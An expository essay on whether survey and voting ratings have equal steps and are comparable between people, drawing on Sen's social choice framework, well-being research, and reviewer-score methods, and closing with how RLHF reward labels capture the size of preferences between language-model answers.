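One reply to the sceptics is that ratings predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's ratings of their feelings with what they did later. They used roughly 700,000 observations from surveys that followed the same people over time, covering 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their neighbourhoods, partners and jobs, and to go to hospital. A single rating predicted these events better than a collection of social and economic facts about the person. The relationship was "fairly close to linear", so each step down the scale went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving.

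The predictions show that ratings are useful, but an ordinal measure can predict just as well. Bond and Lang anticipated the argument from prediction and gave school tests as a counterexample. Test scores predict wages and employment, though they are generally agreed to be ordinal.

The straight line is more interesting, because a merely ordinal scale need not produce one. But it relates ratings to actions, not to the underlying evaluation. Suppose that workers who rate their jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have true satisfaction levels of 1, 4, 9 and 16, and that 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of them quit, respectively. Quitting falls by 5 percentage points with each step on the rating scale, although the steps in satisfaction are 3, 5 and 7. The line is straight because ratings and quitting both depend on the square root of satisfaction.

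Kaiser and Oswald found similar lines for very different decisions, and it would be a coincidence if the two bends matched every time. But they might match because people consult the same inner sense of how things are going when they fill in a form and when they decide to leave. We could then define the scale of satisfaction by the chance of leaving, which would make the steps between ratings nearly equal. Bond and Lang warn that a different outcome might give a different scale, and ask why we wouldn't study the outcomes directly. Kaiser and Oswald's result is therefore strong evidence that ratings are useful, but only modest evidence that their steps are equal. They admit that nobody knows how people use a scale without units. In *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser told Oxford Sparks that the pattern might not hold in poorer countries.

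### Self-rated height

The reporting function is hard to study because we can't see happiness directly. Oswald therefore studied height, which people can feel and a researcher can measure. In February 2007 he asked 219 students at Warwick University how tall they felt for their gender. They marked a line from "very short" to "very tall", which he coded from 0 to 10, and then had their height measured.

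Ten extra centimetres corresponded to about 2.6 more points on the scale among the 106 women and about 2 more among the 113 men. A straight line fitted each group well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.81. When Oswald combined the groups, he found a slight bend, but allowing for it raised the share of variation explained only from 56% to 57%. Within each group he could not reject a straight line.

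Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the test with about 2,100 people across two surveys in Britain and America. They calculated the average height of the people who chose each rating and checked whether these averages were evenly spaced. The spacing was mildly uneven for height and somewhat more uneven for weight.

This is the most direct evidence that people can use a scale with roughly equal steps, because the quantity being rated was also measured. But height is an easy case. People grow up with centimetres or inches and can see how their height compares with others'. Adults' heights also vary too little to show whether people respond to differences in height or to ratios, since responding to ratios would also produce an almost straight line between 150 and 190 centimetres. Oswald said only that the result would be important if it extended to other areas.

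### Why people might choose equal steps

The philosopher Michael Plant has offered a reason to expect the steps to be equal. People who answer a survey want to be understood, but a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't come with instructions about spacing. They look for the interpretation that others are most likely to expect, much as two friends separated in a city might both head for its best-known landmark, and equal steps are the obvious choice. Someone who privately made the step from 7 to 8 twice as large as the step from 3 to 4 would mislead everyone who read the answer.

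The argument explains how people could settle on equal steps without agreeing to, but it applies only to people who want to inform others, and voters may care more about winning. It is also weaker for words such as "acceptable", "good" and "very good", which have no obvious spacing. Even people who intend to use equal steps may not be able to judge their own feelings finely enough to do so.

To test what people intend by their ratings, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026 to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then saw a line with a slider for every number and spaced the sliders to match how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions so that the starting layout would not suggest an answer.

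The researchers measured how uneven each person's steps were with a number C, the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. For people who passed the checks on attention and comprehension, the average was 0.17 after corrections for careless placing. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17. In one, which gave 0.12, the researchers told about half of the respondents, chosen at random, to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's.

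Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that people depart from equal steps only mildly. Yet sliders left in their random starting positions would have an average C of only about 0.3, so 0.17 is further from perfect evenness than it sounds. But C can't be negative, so any clumsiness with the sliders raises the average. The uneven patterns also varied from person to person with little system, so they may partly cancel out in a large group. A more serious problem is that people may space the sliders evenly because they know that numbers are evenly spaced. The task therefore supports Plant's account of the convention people try to follow, but it can't show that their feelings rise by equal amounts from one number to the next.

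### How uneven the steps must be to reverse a result

If steps are roughly but not exactly equal, we need to know which conclusions still hold. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated the smallest C that would reverse each of 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. For about 60% of the estimates, some relabelling reverses the direction. When they allowed only relabellings with a C of up to about 0.2, the share fell to 25%. Almost none of the estimates that were discussed in the papers and statistically significant at the 5% level changed direction within that limit.

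This reply establishes robustness whether or not the steps are equal. It is consistent with Bond and Lang, who showed that reversals exist but not that they are all mild. The problem also arises outside research on happiness. In the five leading economics journals, relabelling can reverse 41% of the estimates about well-being, 56% of those about attitudes to risk, 58% of those about trust and 44% of those about political preferences.

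We can apply the same calculation to an election. Let L be the winner's lead in points when the steps are equal, n the number of steps on the scale, and V the variance of the lead from step to step. The smallest C that produces a tie is

C = L / (n × √((n − 1) × V))

as long as every step stays larger than zero. In the three-voter table, A leads B by 3 points on a scale with 10 steps. The leads on the separate steps are +1 four times, −1 once and 0 five times, so V is 0.41 and C is about 0.16. The tie occurs when 4, 5, 6 and 9 count as roughly 4.9, 5.4, 7.3 and 8.8, which gives both A and B about 19.5 points.

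A's victory therefore depends on the steps being more even than they are for the average person in the slider survey. The tie would occur only if all three voters shared this particular pattern, and most uneven patterns would leave A ahead. Still, nobody could be confident that the voters valued A more. Larger elections don't necessarily avoid this problem, because a tiny lead wins whether or not it is statistically significant.

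Claims about how much one thing matters compared with another are much less secure than claims about the direction of an effect. Using Gallup polling data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated how much extra income would make up for the loss of satisfaction associated with unemployment. If the steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. Mild relabellings, with a C of up to 0.2, give anything from $186,000 to $312,000. Across nine papers that included both unemployment and income, the average ratio between the two effects ranged from about 2 to 5 under similarly mild relabellings.

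This seems to conflict with Oswald's remark that such ratios don't depend on the reporting function. He is right for one person at one moment. If a bend in the scale halves the effect of a small change in income on her rating, it also halves the effect of any other small change, so the ratio stays the same. But a survey combines people at different points on the scale. If unemployment mostly moves people from 4 to 2 while extra income mostly moves people from 7 to 8, stretching the lower half of the scale makes unemployment look worse without making income look any better.

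## Whether one person's 7 equals another's

If all three voters in the table use equal steps, voter 1's 5-point preference for A over B is five times as large as a 1-point preference on the same ballot. Score voting treats all voters' points as equal, but voter 1's points may be larger or smaller than those of voters 2 and 3, so we still can't compare voter 1's preference with their 1-point preferences for B.

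### Sen's framework

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen worked out how to state what information a rule needs. He replaced Arrow's rankings with utility functions, which assign a number to each option. A rule turns every profile of these functions, one per person, into a social ranking of the options.

On its own, this change would let a rule use meaningless features of the numbers, such as the choice of unit. Sen therefore represented each assumption about measurement by a set of relabellings. If the assumption is right, these relabellings don't change the information in the profile, so the rule must give the same social order after any of them. Suppes used the same test for statements about a single scale, and Sen applied it to many people's scales at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the main cases.

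| Assumption | Relabellings that must not change the social order | Comparable between people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | Any that keep the order, a different one for each person | Nothing |
| Cardinal, not comparable | aᵢx + bᵢ, with each person's own aᵢ and bᵢ | Nothing |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any that keeps the order, the same one for everybody | Levels |
| Cardinal, comparable units | ax + bᵢ, with a shared a and each person's own bᵢ | Differences |
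| Cardinal, fully comparable | ax + b, with a and b shared | Levels and differences |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | ax, with a shared | Levels, differences and distance from zero |

The multipliers are always positive. Levels can be comparable between voters without units being comparable, and vice versa. If levels are comparable, we can say that voter 1 is better off with A than voter 2 is with B. If units are comparable, we can say that voter 1 would gain five times as much from a switch to A as voter 2 would lose.

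### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Sen's Theorem 8*2 covers the second row of the table, where each person's utilities carry cardinal information but nothing connects one person's scale with another's. With three or more options, no rule then meets the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. The impossibility returns even though the rule may use strength of preference and has to meet only the easier independence condition, independence of the rule, which score voting satisfies.

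To prove this, suppose voter 1 rates A and B at 9 and 4 in one profile and at 6 and 5 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 0.2 and adding 4.2 gives the second pair. A similar relabelling exists for any two pairs of ratings in the same order. So if every voter orders A and B the same way in both profiles, we can relabel each voter's ratings in the first profile so that the ratings of A and B match those in the second.

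The relabelling can't change the social order, because it doesn't change the information in the ratings. It may change the ratings of C and the other options, but the rule satisfies independence, so those ratings don't affect the order of A and B. Society must therefore order A and B the same way in both profiles. This holds for any two profiles that match in each voter's order of A and B, so the rule meets Arrow's independence condition and his theorem applies.

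D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) give the reason in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*: comparing gains requires at least three measurements. A cardinal scale can show that a voter's gain from C to B is twice the gain from B to A. But a rule restricted to A and B can use only one gain per voter, and the size of a single gain means nothing without a unit.

Either a rule must look at other options to set a unit for each voter, which breaks independence, or we must assume that people's scales have something in common. Comparable levels are enough for maximin, which ranks options by how well the worst-off person does under each. Comparable units are enough for adding up utilities. A shared zero is enough for a rule that counts how many people fall below it. Approval voting would work in much the same way if everyone approved of exactly the candidates above zero.

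One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of utilities. This rule needs the last row of the table, because adding the same constant to every utility can change which option wins. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 0 and 16, and another gives them 4 and 9. The square roots add up to 4 for the first option and 5 for the second, so the second wins. If we add 100 to all four utilities, the totals become about 20.8 and 20.6, and the first option wins.

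### Conditions that only the sum satisfies

Assuming comparable units allows a rule to add up utilities, and with a few other conditions it also requires one to. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, with at least three options, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that always produces a social order, works for every profile and meets these conditions:

- The social order of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
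- If nobody has a lower utility for x than for y, and somebody has a higher one, x ranks above y.
- Exchanging people's utility functions among them changes nothing.
- The order stays the same if we multiply all utilities by one positive number, or add a separate constant to each person's utilities.

The proof reduces two options with equal totals to the same list of numbers. Suppose a fourth option, D, has ratings of 4, 6 and 9, which total 19, as A's ratings of 9, 5 and 5 do. Names don't matter, so we can sort both lists, which gives 5, 5, 9 for A and 4, 6, 9 for D. Constants don't matter either, so in each position we can subtract the lower of the two numbers from both. That leaves 1, 0, 0 for A and 0, 1, 0 for D, and sorting again gives 0, 0, 1 for both. None of these steps could change the order of A and D, so they must tie.

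The case of unequal totals then follows. B's ratings add up to 16, so B ties with an imaginary option rated 8, 4 and 4. Everybody rates A one point higher than that option, so A ranks above it and therefore above B.

The theorem's apparent support for utilitarianism depends on its fourth condition. Because that condition lets us add any constant to one person's utilities, a rule that meets it can't take account of who is badly off. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this is why the sum ignores how utility is distributed. When they replaced comparable units with comparable levels and added two further conditions that the sum also meets, they obtained leximin, which compares the worst-off person under each option and, if there is a tie, the next worst off, and so on. Deciding which comparisons are meaningful can therefore settle a dispute about fairness, even if nobody has argued about fairness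 directly.

The median rule also relies on comparable levels, but it isn't leximin because it breaks the second condition. If an option's median rating is 5 and one voter raises their rating of it from 8 to 9, the median stays at 5.

Sen's theory was about a planner or citizen judging what would be best for society, and d'Aspremont and Gevers said explicitly that they were not concerned with committee decisions. Their *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002) explains that such an observer must first choose utility functions that are comparable between people, and that others may reasonably disagree with the choice. Election officials take the ballots as they come, and the choice is in effect built into the counting rule.

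### What the sum and the median need

We can see the difference by changing the ratings of one voter at a time in the table of three voters.

| Change | Totals for A and B | Winner by sum | Medians for A and B | Winner by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 and 16 | A | 5 and 6 | B |
| Multiply voter 1's ratings by 0.3 | 12.7 and 13.2 | B | 5 and 6 | B |
| Subtract 3 from voter 2's ratings | 16 and 13 | A | 5 and 4 | A |
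| Relabel 6 as 8 for everybody | 19 and 20 | B | 5 and 8 | B |

Voter 1 prefers A by 5 points, and the other two together prefer B by 2. If voter 1's points are worth k times as much as the others', A wins under score voting when 5k is more than 2. A and B tie at k = 0.4, and B wins below that. Adding a constant to one voter's ratings, as we did for the harsh marker, never changes the winner.

With the median, adding a constant to one voter's ratings, or subtracting one, can change the winner. If we subtract 3 from voter 2's ratings, voter 2 still prefers B to A by one point, but B's ratings become 4, 3 and 6, so its median falls from 6 to 4 and A wins. Halving voter 2's ratings would also elect A, since that lowers them too. The winner is guaranteed to stay the same only when all voters share the same relabelling, as in the last row.

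The median doesn't need equal steps between grades, so supporters of majority judgment often present it as more cautious than the sum. Unlike the sum, though, it requires different people's levels to be comparable. If the main worry is that some people mark more harshly than others, and everybody's points are about the same size, the sum is safer.

Like harsh and lenient marking, differences in the size of people's points may cancel out in a large electorate. Let gᵢ be the number of points by which voter i rates A above B, and let kᵢ be the true size of that voter's points. A's corrected lead is the sum of kᵢgᵢ over all n voters, which equals

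n × (average k × average g + covariance of k and g)

The covariance is positive if people with large points tend to favour A, negative if they tend to favour B, and zero if the size of people's points is unrelated to their preferences. When it is zero, the winner stays the same. In the three-voter table, voter 1's small point size reverses the result because voter 1 is the only supporter of A.

### Stretching and standardising

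The simplest correction is for officials to stretch each person's ratings to fill the scale, as we earlier supposed voters did themselves. Stretching removes any constant a voter has added or multiplier they have applied, so it gives the same result under every relabelling in the "cardinal, not comparable" row. By Sen's theorem, it must therefore break another condition, which is independence of the rule. A's stretched rating depends on how the voter rated C, and in the earlier example A won after stretching only when C was on the ballot.

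Stretching each voter's ratings to fill the scale treats the gap between the best and worst options on the ballot as mattering equally to everyone. A voter who rates three similar candidates 5, 6 and 5 ends up with 0, 10 and 0, the same as someone who adores the second and fears the others. If welfare consists in satisfying desires, we could perhaps count everybody's best outcome as equally good and everybody's worst as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with expensive tastes and people who have learned to want little pose problems for this approach. A better defence is that every voter should count equally, which is also an argument for short scales, but then the stretched ratings no longer measure strength of preference.

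A gentler correction is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the three-voter table, this gives A a total of 2.43, B 1.07 and C −3.50. But without C, each voter's two ratings become 1 and −1, and B wins by 1 to −1. Standardising has the same problem as stretching, because its unit also depends on the other options.

Standardising each person's ratings assumes that people's real opinions have the same mean and spread. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, object that this mixes up differences in how people use the scale with differences in what they feel. If someone is happy with every part of her life and rates each part between 80 and 90, standardising makes her look average.

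Economists who follow the same people over many years often subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. This removes a constant tendency to rate high or low, but it can't correct for how much of the scale a person uses, or for a change in how they use it.

Standardising each rater's scores is more reasonable if each rater gets a large random batch of items, because the batches will then be of similar quality. It is hard to rely on with small batches. If a reviewer scores only two papers and gives them different scores, the standardised scores will always be 1 and −1, so only the order of the two papers is kept. John Langford, who chaired the programme of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, reported: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

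### Reference items that everybody rates

To separate opinions from scale use, researchers can ask people to rate something whose true value is the same for all of them. Suppose two people rate their own lives at 7 and 6. Both then read about an invented person with a steady job and a bad back. The first rates that life 6, and the second rates it 3. The second person seems to rate more harshly, and so may be more satisfied with life than the first. Gary King and colleagues proposed such descriptions, known as anchoring vignettes, in 2004.

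The method assumes that both people imagine the same life when they read the description, and that they judge it by the standard they apply to themselves. The economist Angus Deaton and others have questioned the first assumption. Readers may sympathize with the invented person to different degrees, and may fill in missing details from their own circumstances, as someone with a bad back might when reading about back pain. Researchers have developed the method only for scales with a few options, where Bond and Lang's worry about differences within each category applies.

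Benjamin and colleagues also used vignettes, but added calibration questions that aren't about anyone's life. One question asks people to rate how dark a circle is on the same 0-to-100 slider they use to rate their happiness. Everyone sees the same circle, so if one person says 60 and another says 75, the difference should come from how they use the slider or from simple error.

After accounting for errors, each person's answers to the calibration questions were close to a straight-line function of anyone else's. Two numbers therefore describe how a person uses the scale. The shifter moves all their answers up or down, and the stretcher spreads them out or pulls them together. Suppose one person rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, and another rates them 20, 50 and 80. The second person's answers are 1.5 times the first's, minus 25. If the first person rates her satisfaction with her life at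 60, the second would rate the same level of satisfaction at 65.

This correction doesn't break independence the way stretching does, because the extra measurements needed to set a unit come from the circles, which stay the same whoever is on the ballot.

The main sample had 3,358 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those who gave high answers to the calibration questions also tended to rate their own well-being highly, and those who spread their answers widely on the calibration questions tended to do the same on the well-being questions. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different kinds of question. When people answered again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variation in shifters (how high people tend to answer) and nearly nine-tenths of the variation in stretchers (how widely they spread their answers) had persisted.

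Correcting for differences in scale use changed some findings much more than others. When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for both scale use and errors in answering, the variance of well-being fell by more than half, so surveys may greatly overstate how unequal people's well-being is. The links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income barely changed, but several of the links between anxiety and such characteristics changed more, because demographic groups used some parts of the scale more similarly than others. On calibration questions with an average answer near 70, many groups' averages were also near 70, but on questions with an average near 55, the group averages differed more.

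As a check, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to state their height in ordinary units and to rate it from 0 to 100. The ratings matched the stated heights better after the correction, which supports the method for quantities with a physical measure. Applying it to feelings also assumes that people turn satisfaction into numbers the way they turn darkness into numbers. Judging by the three-fifths figure, this is only partly true. Vignettes about life satisfaction could in principle capture the rest, but they bring back the problems that the circles avoid.

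Even a perfect correction for scale use might miss differences in what the ends of the scale mean to people. The slider runs from the "lowest level possible" to the "highest level possible", and two people who place a circle at the same point may still imagine the best possible life differently, one as contentment and the other as ecstasy. Calibration questions can show that they use the slider the same way, but not that its ends stand for the same feelings.

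With a realistic number of calibration questions, estimates for any one person are noisy and biased, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages, variances and correlations for whole groups instead. These corrections are enough for research on well-being, but they don't offer a fair way to correct an individual ballot. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, Caspar Kaiser calls the approach a major methodological innovation but wants to see it tried on more diverse and reliable samples.

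### Using ratings from scales we know nothing about

Researchers who distrust all of these corrections usually fall back on rankings. But Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that ratings can carry some information beyond their order, even if each rater might distort the scale in any way that keeps the order. Such distortions would seem to leave only the order informative, as Morreau found for graders with unknown thresholds.

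Suppose we want to know which of two items is better, and two raters each score a different one, assigned at random. Neither rater compares the items, so with rankings alone we can do no better than a coin toss. Choosing the item with the higher rating doesn't always improve on that. If one rater never scores above 4 and the other never scores below 5, this rule always picks the item the lenient rater scored, which is the better one half the time.

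Wang and Shah also showed that no other fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin flip. Any such rule must choose the lower-rated item for some pair of ratings. If the two raters use the scale identically and would both give the items those ratings, the rule will be wrong at least half the time.

The solution is to choose the higher-rated item with a probability that depends on the gap between the ratings. If the gap is d, Wang and Shah choose it with probability

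(1 + w(d)) / 2

where w can be any function that rises with d and stays between 0 and 1, such as d / (1 + d). With no gap the choice is a coin toss, and with a large gap the higher-rated item nearly always wins.

Suppose item X is better than item Y. The strict rater would give X a 4 and Y a 2, while the lenient rater would give X a 6 and Y a 5. There are two equally likely ways to hand out the items.

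| Who rates X | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Gap | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Lenient rater | 6 | 2 | 4 | 90% |

The rule chooses correctly 57.5% of the time on average. It works because the gap between the two ratings is larger when the higher-rated item is actually better. Leniency and quality push the ratings apart when the lenient rater has the better item, and partly cancel out when that rater has the worse one. Using the rule doesn't require knowing who is lenient, or by how much.

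When one rater always scores higher than the other, as here, the chance of a correct choice is

½ + ¼ × (w(larger gap) − w(smaller gap))

This is always above one half but can be as close to it as we like. Suppose the strict rater would give X 2.01 and Y 2, and the lenient rater would give them 8.01 and 8. The two possible gaps are 6.01 and 5.99, and the rule is right about 50.01% of the time, or one extra correct choice in 10,000. No choice of w guarantees a minimum gain. If the raters may use only whole numbers and each would give X and Y the same rating, there is no gain, because the proof requires every rater to score the better item strictly higher.

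The protection also makes the rule less accurate than it could be when nothing is wrong with the ratings. In a simulation by Wang and Shah, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss when one rater added a large constant to every score. When both raters reported true values, it made about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss, whereas choosing the higher rating would have made none.

Suppose many people each score one of two items, as when a company shows each visitor one of two designs for a web page. Wang and Shah proved that choosing the item with the higher mean or median score is not guaranteed to beat a coin toss, however many raters there are. A single rater with an enormous bias can decide which mean is higher. They also devised a rule that beats a coin toss in every case. It pairs up the raters, makes a randomised choice for each pair and follows the majority of those choices.

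The result also extends to longer lists, where rankings do carry information. Each rater scores a random pair of items, and the aim is to recover the exact order of the whole list. If every order is equally likely beforehand, a randomised rule that uses the scores succeeds more often than any rule that uses only the comparisons, whatever the distortions. The rule starts with an order that agrees with all the comparisons, then uses the scores where the comparisons don't settle which of two neighbouring items is better.

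This is consistent with Sen's framework because Wang and Shah don't impose his requirement that relabellings that carry no information leave the result unchanged. Relabelling the ratings in their rule changes its chance of being right, but that chance stays above what rankings can achieve. Sen's requirement makes sense for a constitution, where people would object if the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of units. It is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible.

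Their result holds only if all the raters perceive the same order of merit, apart from random errors, though they may report it on distorted scales. The three voters don't meet this condition. Voter 1 rates A above B, and the other two rate B above A. If these are their considered opinions, the three ballots can't all reflect a single scale of merit.

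## What a reward label has to measure

Developers who train a language model on people's judgements also need a single scale of merit for answers to very different questions. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to a prompt (a user's question or instruction), and a labeller picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that labellers picked. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise its average score over many prompts, while keeping its behaviour fairly close to the original. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, but makes the same statistical assumptions.

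Each label compares answers to one prompt, while the average covers all prompts. The difference matters because training rarely improves every answer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 test examples through a DPO run. The overall fit improved, but 27% of the examples ended with a worse fit than they started with.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts. If the medical correction is worth 100 units and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 units, although B wins on two of the three prompts.

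Prompts correspond to the voters in Sen's framework. Every model answers every prompt, so adding 50 to all the scores for one prompt raises every model's total equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but multiplying those scores by 50 can change which model has the highest total. A developer therefore needs score differences, but not score levels, to be comparable between prompts. This is the "comparable units" row of Sen's table.

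### Sizes from choice frequencies

A single choice between two answers has no size, so developers infer one from how often people would make it. They use the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a labeller picks the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Solving the formula for the difference in rewards gives r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labellers who pick the first answer.

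| Share who pick the first answer | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

Developers train a reward model by looking for the scores that make the labellers' choices most likely, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Only differences between scores for the same prompt enter the formula, so the data can't determine the general level of scores for any prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and warns that a reward model is not "an absolute measurement device". The missing level doesn't matter for averaging.

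Comparisons reveal the size of the difference between two rewards only through people's inconsistency. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an unlimited supply of comparisons would reveal about the rewards behind them. The comparisons would reveal cardinal information if labellers' mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry curve, because labellers would then make more mistakes when two options were close in value. Without any mistakes, the comparisons would reveal only ordinal information. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the exact form of the mistakes, and that many other forms would not reveal cardinal information.

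Real datasets also rarely contain the frequencies. Most pairs of answers have a single label, so the reward model has to use people's choices on similar pairs to estimate how often they would agree.

Even an exact frequency may measure the wrong thing, because it depends on how easily people can see which answer is better, which need not match how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases, so the formula gives both improvements about the same size. It can even give the spelling correction the larger size. If a wrong dose is so hard to spot that only 60% of labellers pick the correct answer, that correction gets a difference of 0.4, while correcting a misspelt word that 99% notice gets 4.6.

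### Two developers with the same labels

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the model its developer likes best, however many comparisons it has.

Suppose only two models are available, and they differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better medical answer, and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other cares more about poetry. If their labels record only which answer is better, the labels will be identical. Any training method that relies on them will then produce the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they like less.

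The theorem assumes that labellers make no mistakes, so each label gives only an order. If labellers made mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the two developers' labels would differ in frequency, and a training method could tell them apart. The case against RLHF in practice therefore rests on the spelling example and others like it, as well as on the theorem.

Whitfill and Slocum offer further evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. They collected direct statements of how much better one answer is than another, and found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than the logistic curve they say the model implies. This argument seems mistaken, because the model assumes a logistic shape for the random error in judging one pair of answers and allows the differences themselves to have any distribution across pairs.

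The theorem also doesn't show how often the problem arises. If one model is better on almost every prompt, comparisons will usually be enough to find it.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A labeller picks the better answer and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Training fits the differences between the answers' scores to these amounts. If the amounts are accurate and cover every pair of answers, this method always finds the available model that the developer likes best.

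*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that many newer datasets record preferences in several ordered grades, not just a winner. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to rating scales because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a 5 on a five-point scale isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1.

Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, valued improvements for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. One high value was 6.34, for replacing an answer that contained only the error message "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures. One low value was 0.13, for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family".

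To check that the amounts weren't noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on plain choices, then used both to predict amounts that neither had seen. The first model had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. Part of that advantage could come from learning the typical size of the amounts, since only the first model had been trained to predict them.

In a more telling experiment, labellers judged the trade-off itself. They first judged answers to three prompts, by choice and by amount, and then said which of two models they would prefer if the models differed only on those prompts. In 401 such cases, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, and training on choices did so 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33% (they add up to more than 100% because a tie counts as a success for both).

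This supports the main claim, since the labellers' final choice is the kind of preference that the theorem is about. But someone who has just put prices on three improvements may just add them up when choosing between the models. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a chance finding more likely. And plain choices were right in five of six cases.

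They then trained a small open language model, Mistral-7B. In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the exact differences, training on them gave a 50% higher average reward than training on their direction alone. The gains were smaller with the labellers' real data.

| | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that labellers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
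| Same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as another AI model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match Whitfill and Slocum's prediction. The model trained on amounts gets no more pairs right overall, but it does better on the important ones and worse on style. But both models are close to guessing and lose more than 94% of their contests with GPT-4. The advantage on the measure weighted by amounts ranged from about 4 to 28 percentage points, depending on how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they don't show that the method would help a stronger model.

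The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, but their labellers hadn't asked the questions themselves, and it isn't obvious how much someone should offer to correct a stranger's medical advice. The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller. That is reasonable for a few dollars, but people can't offer more than they have, so the amounts may understate the largest differences, which are the ones the method is meant to capture.

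Whitfill and Slocum collected some labels as amounts of money and others as values relative to one reference improvement, whose value they set at 1. They then divided each labeller's numbers by that labeller's standard deviation, which assumes that no labeller cares more than another.

That assumption suits their purpose, because they aim to satisfy only the developer and treat the labellers as stand-ins for the developer. But the labellers were not interchangeable, as agreement between them was only about 67% on a small set of items that Whitfill and Slocum used to compare them.

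### Gambles and comparisons across prompts

Another of Whitfill and Slocum's theorems suggests that ordinal comparisons can be enough for alignment if they involve more than one prompt at a time, although the two conclude that alignment "needs" cardinal feedback. Suppose the developer compares whole models, saying only which of two is better, and these choices meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. The choices then fix the score of every answer, up to one unit shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt, which is exactly what averaging needs.

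Whitfill and Slocum point out that comparing two complete chatbots might take a labeller weeks. Comparing two corrections is easier. A labeller could choose between correcting a spelling error for certain and correcting a medical answer with probability p. If the labeller is indifferent at p = 1/500, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as the spelling correction, which matches the earlier values of 100 and 0.2. People are bad at judging such small probabilities, so it may be better to ask labellers how many spelling errors they would leave in place to correct one medical answer.

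The gamble must combine different prompts. Gambles between answers to a single prompt would reveal the relative sizes of the differences between those answers, but the unit would be specific to that prompt, so those differences couldn't be compared with differences on other prompts. The two developers who disagreed about medicine and poetry could agree about every such gamble and still want different models. Sen's result about people applies to prompts in the same way.

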